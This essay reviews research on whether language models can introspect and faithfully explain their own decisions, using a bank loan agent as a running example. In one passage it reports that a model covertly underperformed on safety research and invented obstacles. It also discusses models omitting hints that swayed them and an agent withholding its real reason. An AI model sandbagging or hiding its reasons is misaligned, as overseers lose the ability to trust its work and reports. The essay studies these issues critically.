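With the professor hint and 16 traces, the chance that at least one trace mentioned the hint was close to 90 per cent for one model but below 50 per cent for the other two. When the hint was hidden in data attached to the question, sampling more traces hardly raised the chance. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase for the professor hint as a sign that many of the omissions were mere incompleteness. But a model that mentions a hint in only one trace in eight has about an 88 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16. If a bank's model mentioned a factor in its loan decisions at that rate, and each refused applicant got one letter of explanation, seven letters in eight would leave that factor out.

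### Looking for the cue inside the model

The text of an explanation can't show whether a model used a hint without mentioning it, so Eftekharizadeh looked for the hint's influence inside three small models. The hint was the sentence described earlier about an expert picking a particular wrong option. It strongly swayed the models' answers, but their explanations almost never mentioned it.

Each test prompt contained the question with its cue, an answer naming the expert's option, and the words "Why did you choose" that option, followed by "Because". The answer was fixed, so changing the model's activations could affect only the explanation. Eftekharizadeh also wrote a second version of each prompt, where the expert picked a different wrong option. If the model uses the cue when writing its explanation, changing what the activations represent about the cue should make the explanation more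 like the one the model would write for the second version.

Almost any interference with a network changes its output a little, so every intervention needs a control, much as a drug trial needs a dummy pill. Eftekharizadeh's measure is

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

$I_C$ is an intervention meant to work through the cue, and $I_0$ is a similar intervention that carries no information about which option the expert picked. $\Delta$ is how far an intervention moves the explanation. In the main test, 0 means no movement and 1 means as much movement as changing the expert's choice in the prompt causes. Only the difference between $\Delta$ for $I_C$ and $\Delta$ for $I_0$ counts as evidence that the explanation uses the cue.

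Eftekharizadeh applied this idea to three kinds of evidence that researchers often use.

**Attribution.** Researchers disable or replace parts of a network one at a time to see whether a few of them account for most of an effect. Parts that matter a lot to the explanation do not necessarily carry the cue, because some parts matter to almost any text the model writes. The control was a random set of parts of the same kinds from the same layers. The most important parts had 1.85 times the effect of the random ones, less than the factor of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had required in advance. The effect was also too weak compared with its variation between questions.

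In the transport test, researchers copy activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produces the explanation. This moved the explanation by 0.194 on the test's measure. As a control, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from a run in which the expert had picked a different option, which moved it by 0.189. With better-matched prompts, the difference between the two was indistinguishable from zero. The explanation might therefore shift whichever run the activations come from, just as a loan officer's explanation might change if someone slipped any page from another file into her notes.

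Researchers look for directions, which are patterns in a model's activations from which they can read a piece of information. Eftekharizadeh found directions that revealed almost perfectly which option the expert had picked. This isn't surprising, since the cue is in the prompt and the model processes it again when it writes the explanation. To test whether the explanation depended on this information, Eftekharizadeh erased these directions from the activations.

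Erasing the direction had its largest effect in Llama-3.2-3B, where it moved the explanation by 0.0028, or about 0.3 per cent as much as changing the cue did. This effect was tiny, but clearly larger than that of erasing a random direction with similar statistical properties. Eftekharizadeh added another control, which repeated the whole procedure for finding the direction after scrambling the labels that recorded which option the expert had picked. The resulting direction should have had nothing to do with the cue, but erasing it reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. At 70 per cent, only about 0.0008 of the original 0.0028 would be specific to the cue. The result failed because a control had to reproduce clearly less than half of the effect.

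The other two models failed differently. One showed no detectable effect, and the other showed an effect about 0.01 per cent as large as that of changing the cue. A fourth model passed one test, in which Eftekharizadeh replaced the information about the cue instead of erasing it. But the real intervention changed the activations about three times as much as one control did and twelve times as much as the other, so its larger effect may have come from the size of the change rather than from the cue.

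Eftekharizadeh concludes that use of the cue is "not established", not that it is absent. The main test changed one direction at one position in the text, at the layer where the cue was easiest to read. The cue might affect the explanation at another layer, through several positions at once, or in a form that these methods can't detect. Sometimes the cue also did not change the models' answers, so they had to explain an answer they would not have given themselves.

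The study therefore provides little evidence about whether models have access to their reasons, especially since the largest of these models is far smaller than today's leading ones. But it is a strong reason to distrust claims that a model "knows" why it answered when the only evidence is that the relevant information was found in its activations. If researchers claimed that the bank's agent was aware of the postcode's influence, we should ask whether they would have got a similar result with scrambled postcodes.

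### Not knowing and not saying

Suppose the bank's agent refuses an applicant because of her postcode, but its letter mentions only her income. The agent may *lack access* to its reason, meaning that the postcode's role in the decision doesn't affect how it writes the letter. It may *have access without naming the reason*. The postcode's role might affect the letter, for example by making the agent dwell on her income, but the agent doesn't mention it because nobody asked or because such letters rarely mention postcodes. Or the agent may be *withholding* the reason because the bank would overturn the decision if it knew.

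The volunteers who took the dummy pill seem mostly to have been unaware of its influence. Many of Grassi and colleagues' participants knew about the swaps and didn't mention them, although knowing what they had chosen didn't mean they knew why. Most were probably not trying to deceive anyone, and several thought they had pressed the wrong key.

A model that mentions a hint in its trace but not in its answer may not be withholding it. Young searched models' traces and final answers for words connected with the hint, such as "professor". On average, these words appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the traces but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. But the prompts asked the models to select an answer, not explain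 it, so they had little reason to mention the hint there. The word search also couldn't show whether a trace relied on the hint or only mentioned it.

Other settings provide better evidence of something like withholding. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that staff had seen it invent obstacles. This behavior looks more like concealment than an omitted hint does, although OpenAI did not establish exactly what caused it.

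The bank could ask its agent directly whether the postcode affected the decision. If the agent says yes, it might have access to its reason, or it might just agree with any suggestion, like the people who credited Maier's useless hint. The bank would also need to ask about refusals in which the postcode made no difference. An agent with access to its reasons should say yes only when the postcode affected the decision. Models can sometimes report accurately on preferences that researchers have trained into them, so researchers could also test whether training makes models better at answering questions like the bank's.

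### Training models to mention what influenced them

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* describes an attempt to train two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to explain their answers faithfully. The researchers inserted either an extra word or a biased remark, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into questions. In one example, the model must decide whether Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, wanted to be helpful or to take credit. If adding the word "secretly" before "stayed late" changes the model's answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", its explanation should mention the secrecy. If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave it out.

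For each question, let $\mathcal{I}$ be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 if it didn't, and let $\mathcal{M}$ be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 if it doesn't. During training, the model received a reward whenever the two matched. The researchers measured its success by the correlation between them over a whole set of questions, a metric called Phi-CCT:

$$\text{Phi-CCT} = \operatorname{Corr}(\mathcal{I}, \mathcal{M})$$

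Suppose an insertion changes 50 answers out of 100. If the model mentions it in 40 of those 50 cases and in 10 of the other 50, the score is 0.6. A model that always mentions the insertion, or never does, scores zero. Planted-hint tests usually count only the answers that changed, so a model that mentioned every hint would get a perfect score.

Both models scored near zero before training. Afterward, Llama scored 0.54 for inserted words and 0.66 for biased remarks, and Qwen scored 0.40 and 0.61. The ability carried over to kinds of question the models had not trained on, with scores as high as 0.69. The researchers found no sign that the models were getting the reward by copying more of the prompt into their explanations. But the explanations became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion.

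In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became fairly good at this, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.66. But when they explained their answers in their own words, they still did not mention the influences, and often wrote that the inserted word had made no difference.

The researchers recorded which insertions changed the original model's answers but didn't update these records as training changed the model, so some of the improvement may have come from changes in the model's decisions rather than from better explanations. They also counted an explanation as mentioning an insertion if it contained the inserted word or a variant, even if it didn't say that the word had affected the answer.

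It is also unclear what the models learned. If they had learned to detect whatever influenced their answers, a model trained on inserted words should also have started to mention biased remarks. Llama did so only slightly, with a score of 0.18, and Qwen did not. Neither model improved when trained on biased remarks and tested on inserted words. Perhaps the models mostly learned which kinds of question make a teacher's opinion likely to sway them, something an outside observer could also learn.

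## Whether a model knows its reasons better than an outsider does

A bank that wants to know why its AI agent refuses loan applications can ask the agent, or have an auditor change details on the forms and see which decisions change. Asking is at most more convenient unless the agent has privileged access to its reasons, meaning that its answers are more reliable than anything the auditor could find out with the same effort.

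Most experiments check whether a model's self-reports are right without comparing them with an outsider's guesses about the model. Researchers disagree about whether introspection requires an advantage over outsiders. Much of this argument concerns an example in which a language model guesses its own sampling temperature.

### Guessing a temperature

A model's *temperature* is a setting that controls how random its output is. The network gives each possible next token a score $z_i$, and the program picks token $i$ with probability

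$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1 the program is four times as likely to continue "Elephants are" with "large" as with "purple". At 0.5 it is 16 times as likely, and at 2 only twice as likely, so high temperatures produce stranger text. Whoever runs the model chooses the temperature, and the network never receives it as an input.

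In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked one of Google's Gemini models to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether the model's temperature setting was high or low. At a low temperature, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, noted that this was simple and factual, and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding for love, noted the unconventional imagery, and answered "high".

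Comșa and Shanahan count these answers as introspection in a "lightweight" sense, which requires that a model's self-report accurately describe an internal state and that a causal process link that state to the report. Here the temperature affected the sentence, and the sentence affected the answer. They do not count a Gemini model's claim that it read its poem about elephants aloud several times while revising it. The model cannot read aloud, and it was probably imitating how human writers describe their work.

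In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) think this definition is too easy to meet. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature, wakes her, and shows her the thermometer. If she reads it and says that she has a fever, her report is accurate and the fever caused it, but she has not introspected. Song and colleagues propose that a system introspects only if it learns about its internal states through a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The model's guess about its own temperature fails this test, because a third party could make the same guess by reading the sentence about elephants.

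Researchers asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a factual, "crazy" or ordinary sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft), and then to judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The real temperature ranged from 0 to 2. Whatever the setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. In a second test, each model judged its own temperature just after writing a sentence, and other models judged it from the same sentence and prompt. The models judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than the other models did.

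This is also awkward for the lightweight definition, which requires accuracy, because a model that guesses at random between "high" and "low" will be right half the time. But Comșa and Shanahan offered their examples to clarify a concept and did not measure how often the guesses were right. They also chose an older model whose writing varied more with temperature, and Song and colleagues could no longer access it.

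Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, objects that the lightweight account leaves out whoever is supposed to be introspecting. She first argues that a language model has no lasting subject. Each turn of a conversation is a separate run of the network, possibly in a different data centre, and only the text of the conversation connects one run to the next. She compares the "I" in a model's output to the narrator of a fictional diary, who may write beautifully about her feelings but doesn't exist.

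Her second argument starts from the idea that introspection seems to rule out mistakes about whose mental state you are reporting. If you feel hungry, you can be wrong about whether it is really hunger, but you can't sensibly wonder whether the hungry person is you or someone else. When a model reads a strange sentence about elephants, however, whether another model wrote it is an open question. Zakharova compares this to someone who rereads their own muddled paragraph and concludes that they must have been anxious when they wrote it, just as they would have concluded about a stranger.

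Finally, Zakharova argues that the lightweight account, which she takes to include a related proposal by François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, cannot distinguish introspection from ordinary self-regulation. A smart heating system monitors every room, adjusts itself and sends reports to its owner's phone, but nobody thinks it introspects.

The argument about misidentification is convincing in the temperature case. It is less clear that introspection needs a lasting subject, and Zakharova concedes that some people will think a subject could exist for a single run of the network. A bank can leave that question open, but it needs to know whether whatever produced a refusal also shapes the agent's explanation of it. The worry about misidentification suggests a test, in which the bank shows its agent a refusal issued by a different model and presents it as the agent's own. If the agent explained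 this refusal as confidently and as well as it explains its own, its explanations would probably be based on the file rather than on introspection.

Cappelen and Dever (2024) are much more optimistic. In *Introspective Machines*, they reject five objections to machine introspection: that training data offer no direct route to self-knowledge, that a model's knowledge is static while mental states change, that reinforcement learning distorts self-reports, that models themselves deny having inner experience, and that they merely mimic language. They also suggest that models' processing power and skill at finding patterns might let them develop better theories of mind than people have, which could make them more reliable introspectors than people.

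A model with an excellent theory of mind could apply it to other models as well as to itself. Under Song and colleagues' definition, that would be expertise, not introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that some philosophers think people know their own minds by the same inferences they use to understand others. On that view, a model could introspect and still be no better at explaining its decisions than an equally clever outsider.

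Reflection on reasons does not require privileged access either, as the courier robot example shows. But privileged access would make reflection much easier, and would matter most for reasons that nobody has thought to test.

### Teaching a model preferences that nobody could guess

A model that says it prefers flats with natural light may be right only because most people do. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by giving models random preferences. They made up 100 shoppers, each with one kind of purchase to make. Macbeth was choosing a flat, for example, and Thor was choosing a refrigerator. The two options always differed in the same five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100. The shopper picked whichever option had the higher total:

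$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the weight of an attribute and $o_i$ is how highly the option scores on it. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for ceiling height and +40 for quiet, and two flats differ only in these attributes. The first scores 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.5 for quiet, which gives a total of −52. The second scores 0.2 and 0.3, which gives −4, so Macbeth chooses the second flat, although it is noisier and has lower ceilings.

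Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each shopper, without showing the models the weights. They then had the models make new choices for the shoppers and used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate which weights the models were using. The estimates closely matched the intended weights, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87.

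The researchers also asked the models to imagine being each shopper facing two options and, without choosing, to report how heavily they were weighting each attribute. Every choice and every report took place in a separate context, so the models could not work out the weights by looking back at their choices.

Next, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the shoppers and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on 100 new shoppers whose tastes the models had never learned, so the models had to use their own ideas of what such a character would like. The table shows the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used.

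| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's reports, compared with the learned weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training on correct reports as well | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New shoppers, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New shoppers, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models could not guess the weights, so the fine-tuned models were not relying on common sense. At a correlation of 0.5, the reported weights account for about a quarter of the variation in the weights the model used, and at 0.75 they account for more than half. The improvement on new shoppers shows that the models had not merely learned to recite one set of random numbers.

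According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation found between people's reported and actual weights on this kind of task is about 0.80, though some studies found people less accurate. The models came close to 0.80 only after training on correct answers.

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that their models introspected. The fine-tuning that taught a model to choose like Macbeth might also have taught it to describe Macbeth's tastes correctly. Similarly, a new loan officer who spends a month copying a colleague's decisions may come to believe that the bank dislikes lending to restaurants. She then has *stored self-knowledge*, which she can repeat when asked without examining any of her decisions. She would give the same answer on a day when something else had swayed her. To reflect on her reason for a particular refusal, she would need to know what moved her that time.

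The experiment also did not test whether the models knew their weights better than an outsider could. The researchers took the regression estimates as the models' true weights, so they were treating an outsider's method as more accurate than the self-reports. An auditor who could collect enough of a model's choices would not need its self-reports. It is still unknown whether self-reports would be more accurate than the estimates of an auditor who had far fewer choices to work with.

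*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* interprets experiments like this one more favourably. It cites a study in which researchers made a model prefer risky options just by adding a fixed pattern to its activations. The model could still describe this preference, which suggests that an introspective mechanism was at least partly responsible. But a pattern that makes the model favour risky options might also make it more likely to produce the word "risky", without any introspection.

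Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked inside models to see where accurate reports come from. They call a report "introspection" only if it is accurate and *grounded*, meaning that the process it describes produces the report. They repeated the shopper experiment on Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. Models of every size learned to make the choices, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report the learned preferences accurately.

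In a more lightly trained version of this model, the ability to report developed long after the ability to choose. Early in training, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports had a correlation of only about 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, though nobody had trained the model to report anything. A bank that fine-tunes an agent on its past decisions could therefore produce an agent that has learned the bank's old prejudices but can't yet report them.

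Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of the fine-tuning a few layers at a time and found the later version of the model held its preferences five or six layers earlier in the network than the inaccurate version did. They also took a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report its preferences and restricted the fine-tuning to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. The model then reported its preferences much better. Perhaps the parts of a network that put information into words can use a preference only if it is available early enough.

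The researchers then trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on a new shopper. Both models in each pair chose well, but only one reported accurately. For each model, they measured how much every part of the fine-tuning contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the average similarity was 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others.

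This is good evidence that the accurate models were not just repeating something they had learned separately from their choices. The same stored preferences seem to have helped produce both the choices and the reports. But a model could use the same preferences for both without observing itself choose. The experiment supports the view that these models have stored self-knowledge connected to their behavior, but it doesn't show whether a model can inspect a decision as it makes it.

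### Predicting one's own answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder et al. (2025) trained one model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations and a second model, an outsider, to predict the first from records of how it had behaved. In experiments with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, the first model predicted itself better, which suggests that it had information the second could not get from the records. The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks and on tasks that differed too much from the training examples.

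A model might predict its own answers better than an outsider can by simulating itself. If you ask a friend for the first letter of the fruit she would name, she can think "apple" and say "A". She can predict her answer better than you can, but she hasn't learned why she thought of an apple. Singh and colleagues argue that this kind of self-simulation is privileged access without second-order representation. The model computes its answer as usual and then reports one property of it.

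A reply in the LessWrong discussion *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* defends simulation as a way of learning about oneself. It points out that people can learn something about their values by imagining themselves in the trolley problem, where they must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley. From one imagined case they learn what they would do, but to find out which feature of the case decides it, they would have to imagine the case again with something changed. In the same way, a loan agent that could accurately simulate its decision on an application, and then simulate it again with a different postcode, could discover its operative reason without anyone running an experiment on it.

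Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tried to stop models from simulating themselves by forbidding written reasoning. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four kinds of task. In the first three, a model must predict a particular word of an answer it has not yet written, say which of several similar prompts led to one of its own texts, or write clues from which a fresh copy of itself can guess a secret word. In the fourth, it reads a moral dilemma and predicts what it would decide after reasoning about it in writing.

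On average, the models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence of privileged access than it appears, because the other models had never studied the model they were predicting, whereas Binder et al. gave their outsider that opportunity. Forbidding written reasoning also doesn't prevent simulation, since models can now do a lot of reasoning without writing it down.

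The results on moral dilemmas may not involve self-examination. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 predicted its considered decision much better when asked what it would conclude after reasoning than when asked for an immediate answer. Naphade and colleagues looked for the cause in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, and found that the request for a prediction made the network draw information more evenly across the text. They suggest that this made the model analyze the dilemma more broadly and carefully. If so, the model predicted its decision by thinking harder about the dilemma, much as Moran says people find out what they believe by looking at the world.

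van Duijn and colleagues describe a study led by Siyuan Song in which models did not show any advantage. A language model can judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and researchers can also measure how probable the model finds the sentence. If its judgments came from looking at its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match another model's. They did not. However, a person who wants to know whether a sentence is grammatical will think about the sentence and not about her own mind, and a model may do the same even if it could report its probabilities when asked.

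Models also seem to know little about how they behave in general. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a model's description of its own tendencies predicted other models' behavior nearly as well as it predicted that model's own. Models also understated harmful behavior when asked about themselves rather than about a generic agent. Training four models on records of their behavior improved their predictions, but only on the kinds of question they were trained on, and it also changed the behavior they were predicting.

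*Strangers to Themselves* offers an explanation for this. A model's answer to one prompt is represented somewhere in the computation that produces it, so training can connect a report to that representation. But no single computation contains the fact that the model refuses, say, 30 per cent of applications, because that rate exists only as a disposition in the model's weights. This explanation fits the success of self-prediction on simple tasks, but it is harder to reconcile with the results for the invented shoppers. Their preference weights were also general dispositions, yet some models reported them well. Perhaps thousands of consistent examples about named characters gave those models something closer to a stored fact about each one.

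### What would have changed the decision?

If a bank refuses someone a loan, they might ask the agent, "How much would I have had to earn?" An answer such as "You would have got the loan if you had earned £4,000 more" is a *counterfactual self-explanation*. This is among the most useful kinds of explanation an agent can give, and an auditor can check it by resubmitting the application with the higher income.

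The agent could fail by telling the applicant that she would have got the loan if she earned a million pounds, which is true but useless. It could also fail by giving a much more useful answer that is false, such as that another £200 would have been enough.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found both failures. They had seven models predict whether people earned more than $50,000, whether houses cost more than $1.5 million, and whether patients had heart disease. Each case had only two to four attributes, such as age and education, and the researchers collected a model's prediction for every possible combination of values. They therefore knew the smallest change that would have reversed any prediction, and could calculate how far a model's suggestion overshot it:

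$$\text{excess distance} = d(z, z') - d(z, z^{*})$$

Here $z$ is the original case, $z'$ is the altered case the model suggests, $z^{*}$ is the nearest case that reverses the prediction, and $d$ measures the distance between two cases as a fraction of the full range of the data.

When the researchers asked for a change that would reverse the prediction, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually far bigger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 gave a change that worked every time, but on heart disease it overshot by an average of half the full range. When it had to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, it often chose the largest house in the data, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet.

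When the researchers asked for the *smallest* change that would work, the models often suggested changes that were too small. On the income task, the share of suggestions that reversed the prediction fell from 97 to 36 per cent. Across all the models and tasks, only 15 per cent of suggestions were the smallest change that worked, and no model exceeded 32 per cent on any task.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the failures. When they reworded the prediction task 50 times for one model, 91 per cent of its failed suggestions failed under every wording, so the model's decisions were not just too erratic to predict. Models trained to reason were very good at identifying which of several cases was closest to the original. But in 30 reasoning traces from one such model, they found no attempt by the model to predict its own response to the altered case. The model treated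 the predictions as though some other system had made them. Telling it to predict its own responses raised its success rate only from 21 to 23 per cent.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to edit a text as little as possible so that their own verdict on it would change. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative in one task, and how two sentences were logically related in the other. Larger models did much better, with the share of edits that worked rising by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, had found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success.

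The difference in tasks probably explains much of this disagreement. If a review calls a film terrible, a model can change "terrible" to "wonderful" and be confident that its verdict will change, without knowing anything about itself, because any competent reader's verdict would change too. But a model can't work out from general knowledge the exact age at which it starts to predict an income above $50,000. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how close an edited text was to the original, but did not identify the smallest edit that would have worked. Larger models may therefore have done better because they understand reviews better, not because they understand themselves better. An outsider who understood reviews equally well might have done as well, but neither study tested this.

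Kalyvas and colleagues also tried asking models to name the main reasons for their verdict before editing the text. The edits became smaller and more often changed the words human readers marked as important, so the explanations were more like human ones. But the edits changed the model's verdict less often, which means the explanations were less accurate about the model.

### Training a model to explain its own computations

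If models rarely look inward unprompted, training might teach them to. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of a network and other models to answer three kinds of question about the network: what sort of text produces a given pattern in its activations, how its output would change if someone replaced some of those activations, and how its answer would change without part of the prompt. They got the correct answers from experiments on the network, and compared the trained models to see which explained it best.

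The last kind of question is closest to asking for an operative reason. Li and colleagues added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and asked what the model Qwen3-8B would have answered without them. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted the outcome exactly in only 9 per cent of cases, mostly because it answered as if the hint had made no difference. After training, it was right 83 per cent of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of about the same size, predicted Qwen3-8B's answers correctly 58 per cent of the time after the same training.

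This outsider had studied the target and still scored 25 points lower than the trained copy. The result is some of the best evidence that a model can have an advantage in finding out what influenced its answers. The trained copy may have got its advantage by simulating the question with and without the hint, but that would still be a good way to find an operative reason. Strictly speaking, the copy was explaining the original network rather than itself, because training had changed the copy.

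The results for patterns in activations suggest that the advantage comes from an explainer's similarity to the target model. The researchers fed a pattern from Llama-3.1-8B into each explainer and asked what kind of text would produce it (for example, "city names"). They scored each description by how well it predicted when the pattern would appear. On activations from ordinary text, the trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored about 50 out of 100, and Llama-3-8B, its immediate predecessor, scored 49. Llama-3.1-70B, which is almost nine times as large as the target, scored at most 34, and Qwen3-8B scored 21.

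So the advantage may come from having a network similar to the target's rather than from being the target. You might read a scan of your own brain better than a stranger could because your brain works like the one in the scan, but your identical twin might read it just as well. The researchers also gave the explainers the activations, so the experiment does not show that a model can find the relevant activations for itself. On Song and colleagues' definition, the target has no privileged access if a close relative can explain it equally well with the same resources. Li and colleagues did not report how well relatives would do on the hints.

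### Better tools for outsiders

Outsiders' methods are improving too. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers learned a great deal from earlier tools for studying activations, but the output was complicated and hard to interpret. Natural language autoencoders instead describe activations in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models as a pair. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

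The descriptions became more informative during training, and the researchers have used them to audit models. A description has to carry information about an activation for the second model to rebuild it. But the second model might get that information from details of the wording that a human would read differently, so a description could work well in training and still mislead an auditor.

Under Song and colleagues' definition, a tool like this could end a model's privileged access without changing the model, by giving outsiders a method that is as reliable and needs no more computation. This makes sense for deciding whether to ask a model about itself, because that depends on the alternatives, though it will seem strange to someone who thinks of introspection as a fact about a mind. The company that built the bank's agent can read its activations, but a bank that rents the agent over the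 internet usually can't. The bank might therefore learn something from the agent's answers about its own reasons that the company could find out more reliably for itself.

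## Whether a model represents its own internal states

Suppose an engineer adds a rule to the bank's loan agent. At one layer of the network, the rule measures the overall size of the activations, and whenever this passes a threshold, the agent prints "my activations were altered". The usual measure of size is the *norm*,

$$\lVert h \rVert = \sqrt{h_1^2 + h_2^2 + \dots + h_n^2}$$

where $h_1$ to $h_n$ are the activations. If there are only two activations, 3 and 4, the norm is 5. If a hacker adds 2 to the first and 8 to the second, they become 5 and 12, and the norm rises to 13. With a threshold of 10, the agent correctly reports that someone has altered its activations.

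The report is accurate, an internal state causes it, and nobody could have produced it from the loan form alone. But the rule only checks whether a number is large, and it would work just as well if the engineer had made it print an unrelated sentence. Singh and colleagues use a similar rule to argue that a system can report reliably on its internal states without representing them.

### When one state is about another

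Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone, which is their version of privileged access. It must also come from *second-order computation*, in which a representation of another internal state produces the report. The engineer's rule meets the first condition, but it gives us no reason to think that second-order computation occurs.

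Every layer of a language model uses other internal states, so using them is not enough to count as representing them. When a model classifies a film review as positive or negative, for example, it computes the answer from its own activations, but nobody thinks it is introspecting. Singh and colleagues also borrow a challenge from the philosopher William Ramsey, who asks what we gain by calling something a representation. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends as the room warms and switches off the heating. We can explain everything the strip does without saying that it represents the temperature.

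Singh and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence that would make a second-order representation more likely. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to several kinds of abnormality, including unusually small activations. The system should also use this state, perhaps by hedging its answer or checking its work. Finally, researchers should be able to separate what the state supposedly represents from the cue that triggers it. The engineer's rule does badly on this last test. A strange but genuine loan application might push the norm above 10 and trigger the rule, while a hacker who swapped activations of 3 and 4 would leave the norm at 5 and go undetected.

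None of this evidence would be conclusive, since philosophers disagree about what makes any state a representation. But researchers can look for it in addition to accurate reports.

### Animals that decline a test

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about animals. J. David Smith and his colleagues studied tasks in which a monkey judges whether a box on a screen contains many dots or few, and can skip a trial instead of answering. Monkeys mostly skip the difficult trials, as people do when they are unsure.

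In 2001 Robert Hampton showed rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, let them choose whether to take a memory test on it. A monkey that took the test got a peanut for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. If it declined, it got a less appealing food pellet. The monkeys did better on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they had to take, which suggests that they could tell whether they remembered the picture.

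The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in 2008 that first-order states could explain results like these. A monkey looking at a borderline box might have equally weak tendencies to answer "many" and "few", and so skip the question. A monkey with a faint memory of a picture might only weakly expect a peanut, and so prefer the certain pellet. On this account, the strength of the memory influences the choice, but the monkey doesn't need to represent its memory as faint.

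Also in 2008, Adam Kepecs and colleagues recorded the activity of brain cells in rats that had to judge which of two smells was stronger in a mixture. Before a rat found out whether it would get a reward, some cells signaled how likely it was to be wrong. Rats were more willing to give up on a trial and start again when they were likely to be wrong. A brain could compute the chance of a reward without representing its own judgment as doubtful, so this result doesn't refute Carruthers. But the experiment identified a signal that researchers could study. Singh and colleagues conclude from this history that progress required evidence from both behavior and the brain.

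Language models are easier to study in one respect, because researchers can record and change any of their activations.

### Predicting and controlling one's own activations

One way to test whether a model can monitor its activations is to ask it to predict them. Li Ji-An and colleagues did this in 2025 with short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". They chose a direction in a model's activations and labelled each sentence "high" or "low" according to how strongly it activated that direction. They then gave the model some labelled sentences as examples and asked it to label new ones. The model did much better than chance, which the researchers took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

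But a model could also get the right answer from a pattern in the sentences. If most sentences about cruelty have the label "high", it can label new sentences by whether they are about cruelty. Singh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the sentences' moral labels before using them to find a direction. The new direction was still a real feature of the activations, but it no longer corresponded to anything obvious in the text. The model's accuracy then fell close to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

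Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers for directions found without moral labels, using only the model's initial encoding of the words, before any layer had processed them. These classifiers matched or beat the model.

They found the same problem in a study of conflicting beliefs, in which researchers gave models false evidence, such as a text implying that the capital of France is Rome, and asked them to predict how strongly each answer would register in their activations. Classifiers that saw only the initial encodings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did about as well as the models. Perhaps models are more easily misled about obscure places than famous ones, and the classifiers could tell which places were obscure. These results show only that the models didn't need privileged access for these tasks, not that they lack it.

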